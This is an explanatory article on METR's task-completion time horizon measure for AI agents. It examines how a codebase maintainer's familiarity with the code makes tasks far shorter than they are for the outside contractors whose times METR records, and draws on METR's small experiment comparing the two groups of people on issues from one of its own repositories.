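# Codebase familiarity and the human times behind AI time horizons

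## How human working time became a measure of AI ability

The task-completion time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take people. An agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of rising horizons has become one of the best-known charts of AI progress. Nearly all the tasks behind the chart are software work. People who maintain a piece of software often finish a job on it several times faster than a skilled outsider can, at least when the job is short. A task's measured length therefore depends on who is timed, and METR mostly times outsiders.

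The measure grew out of a problem with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and an AI system's score is the share it solves. Models score badly when a benchmark is new, but developers improve them until they reach the maximum score, and the benchmark can then no longer distinguish between them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted one scale that could cover both GPT-2, from 2019, and the models of 2025. Richard Ngo had already proposed a measure based on human time in 2023, when he suggested calling a system a "one-month AGI" if it outperforms most knowledgeable people who get a month for the same task. METR timed people working on tasks. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, that the first version of the graph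 dates (if he remembers rightly) from December 2024 and covered only that year's models. The team then extended it to earlier models. GPT-2 came out at two seconds of human working time and OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes, with a doubling about every seven months in between.

### From task times to a horizon

METR pays people to attempt a task and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs an AI agent on the same task, typically eight times, and marks each attempt pass or fail. An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it issue commands and see the results. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark, such as the target the human was aiming for. Across a couple of hundred tasks, agents nearly always succeed at the very short ones and fail at most of the very long ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates against the logarithm of human time and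 finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and t is the time the task takes a human. The function σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and equals one half at x = 0. METR fits h and β separately for each agent, where h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is a slope that sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is 50%.

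Kwa and colleagues adapted this from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests. Test designers normally infer a question's difficulty from how often people get it right. METR instead sets a task's difficulty as the logarithm of its human time, without using the agents' results, so any error in the human time carries over to the difficulty.

For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon h of 60 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter for this agent, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks. METR gives the 80% horizon as h · (1/4)^(1/β), and setting that equal to h/5 yields β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86 in natural logarithms. For a 120-minute task, the difference log 60 − log 120 is −0.693. Multiplying by β gives −0.597, and σ(−0.597) is 0.355, so the agent has about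 a 36% chance of success.

Success falls more gradually with task length than the word "horizon" suggests. This agent still succeeds 23% of the time on four-hour tasks, and it fails more than one attempt in three on half-hour tasks, which are well inside its horizon. These rates are averages, and results can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts new measurements. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so h does not describe how long the agent runs.

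### The tasks and the people on the clock

METR draws its tasks from three collections. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take a person from about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) has a handful of open-ended machine-learning problems, each with a nominal length of eight hours. The 2025 paper used 97 tasks from HCAST and seven from RE-Bench; the suite in use in early 2026 had 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation, for example, takes a person nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules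 inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes.

METR designs the tasks to be self-contained, so that the instructions and files supply nearly everything a person needs.

A baseliner is someone who attempts a task so that METR can record how long it takes. For HCAST and RE-Bench, the baseliners are professionals in the relevant field, hired as outside contractors. They have about five years of experience on average, and most graduated from universities in the world's top 100. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, while METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR pays them for up to eight hours on a task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Rein roughly recalls that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars in total, and possibly low hundreds of thousands.

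There are exceptions. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks, in a web app that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions, because ordinary timing adds several seconds or more and some of these tasks take less than two. On RE-Bench, contractors had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so the task length is set at eight hours, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper. The horizontal axis of the famous chart therefore combines different sources, with employees' times at the short end and contractors' times over most of the rest.

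When several baseliners succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If two people succeed, one in 30 minutes and the other in 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Completion times tend to differ more by multiples than by fixed amounts, and the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure.

The human times exclude failed attempts. This matters because only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench in the 2025 paper succeeded. Rein defends the exclusion by arguing that a success is hard evidence that someone can do the task in that time, while a failure could mean almost anything, for example that METR misjudged the person's expertise, the infrastructure broke, or the person got bored. The bonuses make failures even harder to interpret, because a contractor who expects to struggle does better to give up and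 try another task. Kwa and colleagues computed a time horizon for the baseliners by the same method as for the models and got about an hour and a half, which they attributed largely to this incentive.

Excluding failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, where fewer than half of the baseliners tend to succeed. Random error probably has the opposite effect on the tasks with the longest recorded times, since these are likely to be ones that someone happened to do slowly. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Correcting for this random error might reduce the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though the plausible range in that analysis runs from no reduction to 60%.

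In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the graph rests on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. The sample is small, and the factor of three quantifies this. The direction of the bias is harder to determine, because unusually able baseliners shorten the measured times, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, while baseliners who lack an employee's background knowledge lengthen them.

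### Where horizons stand

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that in March 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite of tasks. It added no other model there through the end of August. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the headline figures secondhand, citing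 The Information. Recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks of about a human working week, and horizons reportedly double roughly every 3.6 months. That is a little slower than the 89-day doubling time METR (2026) calculated in January for the period since 2024.

### Whose hour

Whether a task takes a working week depends on who does it. For example, a random member of the public will most likely never manage to fix a bug in a large, mature software package, so there is no completion time to measure. A skilled programmer from outside the project can fix it after spending some time learning how the package works. A new hire starts in the same position as the outsider and gets faster over the following weeks. A maintainer, who regularly works on the code and decides what goes into it, may have a good guess at the cause after reading the bug report. "Human time"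 could mean the time taken by any of the last three, and those times could be far apart.

METR looks for skilled outsiders to time, people who would naturally be expected to do such tasks and who have reasonable expertise in the area. Rein told Filan that times from people sampled at random would not be very informative, because such people do not do this kind of work. METR wants readers to be able to go straight from "two hours" to a picture of real work.

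He also gives a second reason, which he calls more speculative. Models can answer doctoral-level science questions and solve olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet they struggle with much more ordinary errands, and tests of rare expertise miss this. If METR gives each task to somebody who already has the expertise, the time that person takes should reflect something closer to the number of steps the task requires, and so the ability to keep going through a long piece of work.

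Filan raised a concern about this with Rein. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation, for someone who knows how. Measured by time, the two tasks are equally hard, which seems wrong. Rein agrees that it is important to measure the kind of difficulty that time doesn't capture, but he thinks existing benchmarks already cover it, and METR wants to factor it out.

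The reply works for expertise but not for context, meaning the information that experienced insiders use on a task and that neither the task description nor most outside experts could supply. Skilled outsiders acquired their expertise before starting the task, so the measured time excludes the years that took, but it includes every minute they spend picking up context. METR addresses this by building tasks that need little context and by giving the humans generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, which also start without context. This is fair as a comparison between humans and agents.

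It fits some work better than other work. The person you'd expect to write a one-off data script might well be a contractor who has never met the client. You'd expect a maintainer to fix the bug in the mature package, so Rein's own criterion would pick someone METR does not usually time. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for "a new hire or freelance contractor", which is right for a new hire's first days but less so afterwards. The annotators who estimated times for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, instead assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

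The choice of whose times to use affects the horizon directly, because h and t appear in the formula only as a ratio. If maintainers did every task in the suite ten times faster than METR's baseliners, fitting with the maintainers' times would turn a 60-minute horizon into a six-minute one, with the same slope and the same passes and failures on every task. (On a few issues from one of METR's own repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.) If the maintainers' advantage were large on short tasks and small on long ones, no single factor would convert one horizon into the other, and the slope would change as well.

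## What a maintainer knows that a skilled outsider does not

Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean insider information that neither a task description nor most outside experts could supply. They give the example of a bug in a software package. The package's maintainer can guess at the cause from past bugs, finds the faulty code quickly because she knows the codebase, and knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a more thorough fix. Even a better programmer from outside would have to work all of this out.

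This definition of context excludes any fact stated in the task description and any fact that most outside experts know. Knowing how to use a company's home-made release script is therefore context, but knowing how to use Git, the version-control tool that nearly every programmer uses, is not. Familiarity is the context that one person has built up about one codebase, and it is of little use on another.

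Research on how people read code suggests why familiarity saves so much time. *GazePrinter* (Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues, 2025) describes several reading strategies, including two that are relevant here. A programmer who reads bottom-up goes through the code statement by statement, grouping it into larger and larger chunks until she understands the whole program. A programmer who reads top-down starts with a guess about how the program works and looks for code that would confirm it. Researchers usually see top-down reading in people who already know something about the code, and the same person may read a program bottom-up the first time and top-down later. A maintainer can therefore often start by checking a guess, while an outsider has to read enough of the code to form one first.

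### The parts of familiarity

Suppose customers in Sydney complain that some of their invoices from a billing system have the previous day's date. The system's maintainer has six advantages over an outsider, some of which would be much easier to write down than others.

A maintainer already has a working setup, with the code installed, a test database to run it on and the permissions she needs. An outsider has to install everything and ask for access, which can take longer than the fix. Good written instructions can make up for nearly all of this disadvantage, and a ready-made machine does so even better. METR's baseliners work in a prepared environment, so their times leave out most of the setup time.

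The maintainer also knows the tools the project uses to run tests, move data and release new versions. An outsider has to learn any that are new to her, as METR's contractors found when they worked on its internal issues. If a tool is public, instructions only need to name it because it will have a manual, but a home-made tool may have none. The size of this advantage depends on the outsider, since someone who used the same tools in her last job doesn't have to learn them.

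Then somebody has to find the code that sets the date. The maintainer knows that it is in the scheduling module, where few people would think to look. The outsider searches for the word "date", gets hundreds of results and follows them one by one. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring program comprehension*, tracked 78 professional developers at work, and one of them spent half an hour trying to understand a single class of more than 2,000 lines while looking for a bug. (A class is a unit of code that groups related functions.)

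Knowledge of where things are is hard to put into instructions. A general guide has to cover the whole codebase, because its writer can't know which bug will turn up, and the outsider has to read it all. A note pointing to the faulty file is short, but its writer has to find the fault first, which is most of the work for many bugs. Guides seem to help somewhat. Kuang and colleagues cite a test in which 15 professional developers followed an annotated tour of a Java project and could locate the relevant code more easily. But that project had about 600 lines, while the projects Xia and colleagues studied had between 300,000 and 10 million. When other researchers had a language model write such tours, the tours repeated information already in the code's comments and didn't show what mattered most.

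Kuang and colleagues tried a different kind of guide. They recorded where experienced developers looked while working through a medium-sized codebase, then showed these traces to novices doing the same tasks. Among 40 novices, those who saw the traces went through the files in an order closer to the experts'. The researchers found only "indications" that these novices needed less time, so novices may also need to know what the experts were looking for.

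The maintainer can guess a bug's cause because she remembers past bugs. She remembers that two earlier complaints from Australia were caused by a server set to London time. Both are probably in the project's closed issues, where the outsider could read them, but so are thousands of others, and the outsider doesn't yet know to search for "London". A written list of common causes would help only with recurring bugs.

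The fix also has to follow the project's conventions, many of which are unwritten. For example, every date in the system may have to pass through one particular function. The outsider can try to infer this from the surrounding code, or she can find out when the maintainer rejects her first attempt. The surrounding code doesn't always make the conventions clear. Xia and colleagues examined 200 sessions in which developers had spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand something. Missing or insufficient comments contributed to 46% of the sessions, meaningless names to 38% and inconsistent coding styles to 21%. In one class, successive developers had created similar variables with names like "userName" and "UserName", some visible throughout the program and others only locally, so readers had to keep checking which was which. People who have followed a convention for years may not think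 to write it down for a stranger.

Finally, the maintainer knows the organisation's priorities. A crude patch will do if the company plans to replace the scheduling module next month, but not if a large Australian customer is about to sign a contract. The outsider cannot learn this from the code, so she has to ask or guess. Priorities are about the hardest part of familiarity to work out alone, but they are also about the easiest to write down, because a single sentence of instructions would settle the question.

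Developers don't much like getting this kind of knowledge from documents. Maalej, Tiarks, Roehm and Koschke observed 28 software professionals and surveyed 1,477 others, and found that people prefer to ask each other face to face, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *On the Comprehension of Program Comprehension* (2015). Developers also trust source code more than documentation, as *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) reports in its review of the field. This is reasonable, since documents go out of date and the code is what runs. An outsider who has only a written task description therefore lacks the colleagues whom developers would ask first.

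### Telling familiarity apart from other things

If the maintainer moved to another company's billing system, her general skill and knowledge of billing would still help her, but her familiarity with the old codebase would not. Experimenters have long had to separate familiarity from skill. *Developers' Visuo-spatial Mental Model and Program Comprehension* (2023) cites a survey of comprehension research in which the confounding factors measured most often were programming experience, familiarity with the tools and familiarity with the program under study. METR's baseliners have much less context than average employees and probably more skill, so we can't tell from their times alone how much familiarity helps.

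Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject that the software deals with. Someone who knows the tax rules on invoice dates can use that knowledge on any billing system in the country. A company's own rules, such as which customers get 60 days to pay, are harder to classify because they are about billing but are no use anywhere else. Xia and colleagues interviewed ten developers, and half named unfamiliarity with such "business logic" as a cause of slow comprehension. One called it very common among people who have just joined a project. This cause did not appear in any of the 200 long sessions. The reason may be that the researchers left new projects out of the study, so many of the developers had probably already learned the business rules.

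A clear specification, such as "Every invoice must carry the date in the customer's own time zone", defines exactly what counts as success and can stand in for some knowledge of priorities. But it doesn't help an outsider find the scheduling module, so even a well-specified task can take an outsider many times longer than a maintainer.

METR also studies "messiness", the untidy features of real work that benchmarks usually lack. It counts how many of 16 such features a task has, including irreversible mistakes, an environment that changes during the work, and no way to check the answer. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the 2025 paper averaged 3.2 and never scored above eight, while writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. Most of these features don't depend on who does the task. A billing system that crashes while customers are trying to pay is messy for the maintainer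 too, and she still has all her advantages over an outsider.

The two do overlap in one of the 16 features, which is whether the task requires gathering information that one wouldn't know beforehand. A maintainer may already know it. METR ran a small experiment on a task in which people searched a set of folders for a fact in a research report. It replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files uninformative names and stopped telling people which report to look in. The baseliner time rose from 24 minutes to 53. METR presents this as a test of messiness, but the changes mostly removed information about where things are, which a person who used those folders every day would already know. METR made several changes at once to a single task, so the factor of two shouldn't be taken as typical. The same changes raised the success rate of OpenAI's o1 from 34% to 50%, apparently because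 the original wording had led it to search for a name that didn't quite match the report's.

A brilliant engineer on her first day has skill but no familiarity with the codebase. She will read the code faster than most people, and her experience with other systems helps her make good guesses about where dates go wrong. But she cannot deduce that the company will replace the module next month. METR's baseliners are in a fairly similar position.

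A mediocre programmer who has maintained the system for ten years is in the opposite position. He may fix the invoice bug in five minutes because he has fixed it twice before. If the company asks him to rewrite the billing system to run on several machines at once, his knowledge of the code will still save him from mistakes, but he may not have the skill to do it. Comparing his times with a baseliner's would understate how much familiarity speeds him up. If familiarity makes him eight times as fast, but his weaker skill makes everything take twice as long, he will finish only four times as fast as the baseliner. Any measured gap between maintainers and baseliners combines the effects of familiarity and skill, so it overstates the effect of familiarity if the maintainers are also the better programmers.

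A maintainer who returns to a module after two years still knows the codebase's organisation and conventions, but she is partly an outsider to that module. She has forgotten many details, and her colleagues have changed the code in the meantime. If she is looking for the code that handles dates, she may even go straight to a file that no longer contains it. For measuring maintainer times, how recently a person worked on the code may matter more than how long she has been with the project.

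### How much time people spend understanding code

Xia and colleagues measured how much time programmers spend understanding code, in what they describe as the largest field study on the subject up to that point. Their 78 developers worked on seven projects at two outsourcing companies in China. For two weeks each, software logged their mouse and keyboard activity in every application, giving 3,148 working hours in total. The software classified 58% of that time as comprehension, 24% as navigation (searching, clicking through files and following links), 5% as editing code and 13% as other activities. As a check, two developers labelled four hours of video of their own work, and their totals were within a quarter of a percentage point of the software's.

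Other estimates are similar but rest on weaker evidence. Xia and colleagues consider the older claims of "more than half" anecdotal. An experiment with ten people and two debugging tasks gave 35%. An often-quoted figure of 70% comes from a study of 18 people in which three doctoral students supplied more than 85% of the data. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) gives a median of 50% over 34 code changes, with wide variation between changes, and also notes that hard data are scarce. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of programmers who use an AI assistant on existing code, still cites earlier estimates of 52–70%.

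The developers whom Xia and colleagues tracked were working on their own projects, so the 58% can't be put down to unfamiliarity with the code. Insiders, too, spend most of their time working out what is going on. Not all of that time goes on the project's code. Of the 58 percentage points, 20 were in code editors, 10 in document editors and 27 in web browsers. When the researchers sampled the web pages, the largest group (43%) was searches for solutions to technical problems, on question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow. The researchers also counted reading email in the browser as comprehension. Knowing the codebase better would shorten some of this only slightly.

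On METR's own issues, baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so 80% to 94% of a baseliner's time was beyond what a maintainer would have needed. Typing can't account for much of that extra time if editing takes only about a twentieth of a developer's time. The outsider must be spending nearly the whole session finding things, understanding them, trying things that don't work and getting tools to run.

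Xia and colleagues also found that senior developers spend a significantly smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones. But they grouped developers by years in the profession, so the difference could come from skill, familiarity or both. Developers on projects in the maintenance phase spent a significantly larger share of their time on comprehension than those on projects still in development. One interviewee gave a plausible reason. People kept leaving his maintenance project for newer ones, and because the code had few comments, those who stayed had to read it afresh for every fix. A maintainer can therefore know the code little better than an outsider does.

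Studies of newcomers look at the same problem over a longer period. For *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (1998), Sim and Holt interviewed four people who had recently joined a software team. They compared joining a team to immigrating, because the newcomer has to learn the job, the local customs and sometimes a new language. In *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues studied 18 newcomers on 18 projects and similarly compared a project to a landscape whose features the newcomer gradually gets to know. Interviews like these are good for finding out what people have to learn, but they don't measure how many minutes a given piece of knowledge saves on a given task.

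New hires often take several weeks to become as productive as existing employees, according to *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2017). The paper treats missing technical skills and unfamiliarity with the company's processes as separate possible causes of the slow start. At Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, new hires ranged from fresh graduates to developers with years of experience, so an average ramp-up time includes both people learning to program professionally and people learning only the codebase. Kwa and colleagues cite a human-resources magazine that puts onboarding at anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year. Even a few weeks is far longer than the eight hours for which METR pays a baseliner to work on a task.

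### What 50 recordings of baseliners show

METR's self-contained tasks are supposed to avoid most of this. Kwa and colleagues watched and annotated recordings of 50 attempts to see how baseliners spent their time.

On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit their answer correctly. Some of this is unavoidable, since a maintainer also has to read a bug report before acting on it. But someone doing the same work in her job would already know how to submit it, so she wouldn't need the time that participants in METR's study spent learning how. Kwa and colleagues warn that the times for short tasks are hard to interpret because part of each is a fixed overhead unrelated to the task's difficulty. Five minutes of overhead is half of a ten-minute task and about 1% of an eight-hour one.

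Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of port forwarding, a way of passing network traffic from one machine or program to another. This knowledge doesn't meet their definition of context, because many outside experts have it and anyone can look it up. The baseliners had the expertise but hadn't used this part of it recently, while someone who forwards ports every week would remember the command.

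So even on a self-contained task, someone who did something similar last week has an advantage. Maintainers often have it because their work keeps using the same tools and commands, and no task description can give it to an outsider. Kwa and colleagues call their review a small survey, and they don't break recall time down by task length. If recall still takes about a quarter of the time on long tasks, those tasks would take about a third longer than they would for someone with everything fresh in mind. That effect is modest compared with the multiples METR found when it timed contractors on its own code.

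## METR's timing of maintainers and contractors on the same issues

The multiples come from a small experiment in an appendix to METR's 2025 paper. Kwa and colleagues wanted to know whether their results would carry over to work that somebody needed done, so they ran three AI agents on issues from one of METR's own repositories. They recorded how long the METR staff who maintain the repository took to resolve the issues, and asked outside baseliners to attempt the same ones. The experiment was mainly meant to test the agents, which may be why the comparison between the two groups of people is so small.

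### The issues and how METR graded the work

The repository, eval-analysis-public, holds the code METR uses to analyse its results and draw its time-horizon charts. An issue is a written report of work to be done on a codebase. A developer usually answers it with a pull request, a proposed change that someone else reviews before merging. Kwa and colleagues chose five recent issues that the agents could not have seen in training. One contained two unrelated pieces of work, so they split it into issues 9-1 and 9-2, making six tasks in total. They did not require issues to be checkable by an automatic test, as SWE-bench Verified does.

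Issue 1 is almost entirely a pasted error message. One stage of the data pipeline, the series of programs that turns raw results into charts, had crashed while saving a plot, apparently because the destination folder did not exist. The message names the stage, the missing file and the command that failed, so even someone unfamiliar with the codebase has terms to search for.

Issue 8 has much less for a newcomer to work from. It consists of a short title about reweighting and a one-sentence complaint that the "hierarchical bootstrapping" does not reweight runs. Bootstrapping estimates how uncertain a result is by drawing many random samples from the data, with repetition, and checking how much the result varies between them. METR's version is hierarchical because it samples families of related tasks, then tasks within a family, then attempts at a task. METR also gives tasks from large families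 less weight. Whoever wrote the code would know immediately which weights are meant and when the program should recalculate them, but a newcomer has to find out what the weights are for before she can tell what is wrong.

Maintainers graded the solutions by hand, as if reviewing pull requests. A solution scored 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if the reviewer had small quibbles but could merge it anyway, and 1 if it was ready to merge as it stood. The agents used three models from 2024: GPT-4o, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1. Each agent usually made five attempts at an issue.

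### The times

| Issue | Maintainer time | Baseliner time | Baseliner's score | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16.2 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| 9-1 | 235 min | none | none | – | – |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 13.8 | 64 min |
| 10 | 20 min | none | none | – | – |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

Only four issues have both a maintainer time and a baseliner time, and the baseliner on issue 9-2 worked on a slightly different version of it. Issue 9-1, the only one on which a maintainer spent hours, has no baseliner time.

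The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12. The ratios vary by more than a factor of three, but the differences all lie between 64 and 93 minutes, as one would expect if outsiders needed a roughly fixed amount of extra time to learn the codebase. However, three of the four maintainer times are identical, so it is hard to tell from these data whether unfamiliarity adds a fixed amount of time or multiplies the time by a fixed factor.

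The lower end of METR's headline range of 5 to 18 times comes entirely from issue 8, where the baseliner's solution scored 0.25 and could not have been merged without changes. METR normally excludes failed attempts from its human times. Excluding this one would leave ratios of 14 to 19, with a geometric mean of 16. Alternatively, issue 8 can be kept, with 113 minutes treated as a lower limit on the time this baseliner would have needed for a satisfactory fix. The true gap on that issue is larger than the table shows.

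Four baseliner times also contain a lot of random error. If single attempts are as noisy here as on METR's ordinary tasks (a factor of about three either way) and their errors are independent, an average over four attempts is accurate to within a factor of about 1.7. The 12-fold gap could then easily be anywhere from 7-fold to 21-fold, before allowing for any error in the maintainers' times. The gap is too large to be luck, but its size is very uncertain.

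### Which human time predicts the agents

Kwa and colleagues compared how well the two sets of times predict agents' performance. In their analysis, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a slope of β = 0.86 again, the time-horizon formula predicts that o1 succeeds on a five-minute task 85% of the time and on a 20-minute task 64% of the time. Across the four issues with both times, maintainer times predict an average success rate of 80%, while baseliner times predict an average of 33%, ranging from 29% to 38% by issue.

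The agents' actual average scores were as follows.

| Issue | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9-2 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

On the four issues with both a maintainer time and a contractor time, o1 averaged 0.43. The same calculation for the other two agents, using the same slope and each agent's own horizon, gives similar results.

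| Agent | Horizon | Predicted from maintainer times | Predicted from baseliner times | Mean score on the four issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 56% | 13% | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 76% | 28% | 0.36 |
| o1 | 39 min | 80% | 33% | 0.43 |

All three agents did much worse than the maintainer times predict and about as well as the baseliner times predict. On the two issues without baseliner times, o1 also did worse than the maintainer times predict. Issue 10 took a maintainer 20 minutes, so o1 should have had a better-than-even chance, but it scored zero in all five attempts. Its zero on issue 9-1 is less surprising, since the formula predicts only an 18% chance of success on a task of nearly four hours.

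These are average scores, not success rates. An unmergeable solution can still earn 0.25, while a mergeable one may earn only 0.75. Only four marks are possible, so we can work out roughly how many of o1's solutions were mergeable. Its average of 0.875 over six attempts at issue 1 means five or six were, and its 0.85 over five attempts at issue 9-2 means four or five were. It scored zero on the other two issues. Averaged over the four issues, o1's rate of mergeable solutions was therefore between 41% and 50%, which is closer to 33% than to 80%.

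This result doesn't depend much on the slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the logistic model tends to fit slopes that are too shallow. With a steeper slope of 1.5, the two predictions for o1 move further apart, to 90% and 23%, but o1's actual results are still closer to the lower one.

The number of issues matters much more. Neither set of times predicts what o1 did on any single issue, because it did well on two and failed the other two every time. If each issue counts as one trial that o1 either passes or fails, the probability of exactly two passes in four is about 30% under baseliner times and 15% under maintainer times. That two-to-one ratio is only weak evidence for the baseliner times. GPT-4o gives stronger evidence. It failed most or all of its attempts at each of the four issues, and the probability of failing all four is about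 58% under baseliner times but 3% under maintainer times. However, the three agents mostly failed the same issues, so they aren't three independent tests.

Kwa and colleagues call the agents' results "not inconsistent" with the time-horizon curves if contractor time is used as the task length, and they suggest that horizons may correspond better to the labour of a person with little context. This is a fair reading, but the match could also be partly a coincidence. METR fitted the horizons to automatically graded tasks, and a human reviewer can reject a solution for reasons that no test checks. Stricter grading alone would make the agents do worse than predicted from maintainer times, even if their lack of context did not hurt their performance.

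*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, a blog post, accepts the finding and takes it as evidence against METR's choice of baseliners. It argues that most software development requires a lot of context, so anyone asking when AI will automate programming jobs should compare AI with people who know the code, on tasks where that knowledge helps. This argument is compatible with METR's result, because baseliner times can be better for predicting which issues an agent will solve even though maintainer times are better for measuring how much work the agent has saved an employer.

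### How baseliners and agents failed differently

Issue 11 was the simplest for the maintainers. It asked for simple explanatory comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished in under five minutes, or less than half a minute per file. That is barely long enough to skim a file, so the maintainer presumably knew what each one did without reading it. The baseliner spent about nine minutes per file and scored 0.75.

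The agents made 31 attempts at issue 11 without producing a mergeable solution. GPT-4o's average of 0.02 over 12 attempts corresponds to one score of 0.25 and 11 zeros. Writing comments requires almost no programming ability, and someone unfamiliar with the repository did it in an hour and a half, so the repository must have contained nearly everything an outsider needed. The agents either didn't gather that information or didn't use it properly.

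Kwa and colleagues report a different problem for baseliners, who often lacked knowledge of the tools and techniques in the codebase. They give as examples the questions "what is DVC?" and "what is bootstrapping again?" DVC, or Data Version Control, is a publicly available tool that runs a pipeline stage by stage and keeps track of the results. The agents consistently knew about such things. They could reliably add a missing folder-creation step to one stage of the pipeline, which is the sort of fix issue 1 needs, but they seemed to struggle with the larger context of a real codebase.

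The baseliners' questions affect how to interpret the gap, because they weren't all about METR's code. Bootstrapping is standard statistics, so knowing it is general expertise, as with port forwarding. DVC is a borderline case, since many people who work with data use it but many excellent programmers have never heard of it. Baseliners who used both bootstrapping and DVC every week in their own jobs would probably have finished sooner, even though the repository would still have been new to them.

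It also means that an agent is a different kind of outsider from a baseliner. A baseliner spends part of the 81 or 113 minutes looking up DVC, which an agent doesn't need to do, yet the agent may never manage something that a baseliner needs only patience to do. Two issues with the same baseliner time could therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, depending on whether the baseliner spent that time learning public tools or reading METR's files.

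### Reviewing takes familiarity too

METR also timed the grading. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes per submission, and contractors took eight when METR tried them as graders. Contractors thus took 2.3 times as long as maintainers to grade, far less than the 12 times as long they took to do the work. Checking a proposed fix seems to require less knowledge of the code than finding one, perhaps because the submission shows the reviewer where to look.

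But the contractors' eight-minute reviews were worse. The correlation between different maintainers' scores was 88–91%, compared with only 50–60% for contractors. A correlation measures whether reviewers agree about which submissions are better, so it can be high even if one reviewer always marks more harshly than another. Contractors would presumably have needed considerably longer to grade as consistently as the maintainers, and in that sense 2.3 understates the advantage of knowing the code.

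Maintainers' judgements aren't always so stable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects judged AI-written solutions and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. Reviewers in one small team who discuss the same code every day may well share standards that reviewers on a large public project don't.

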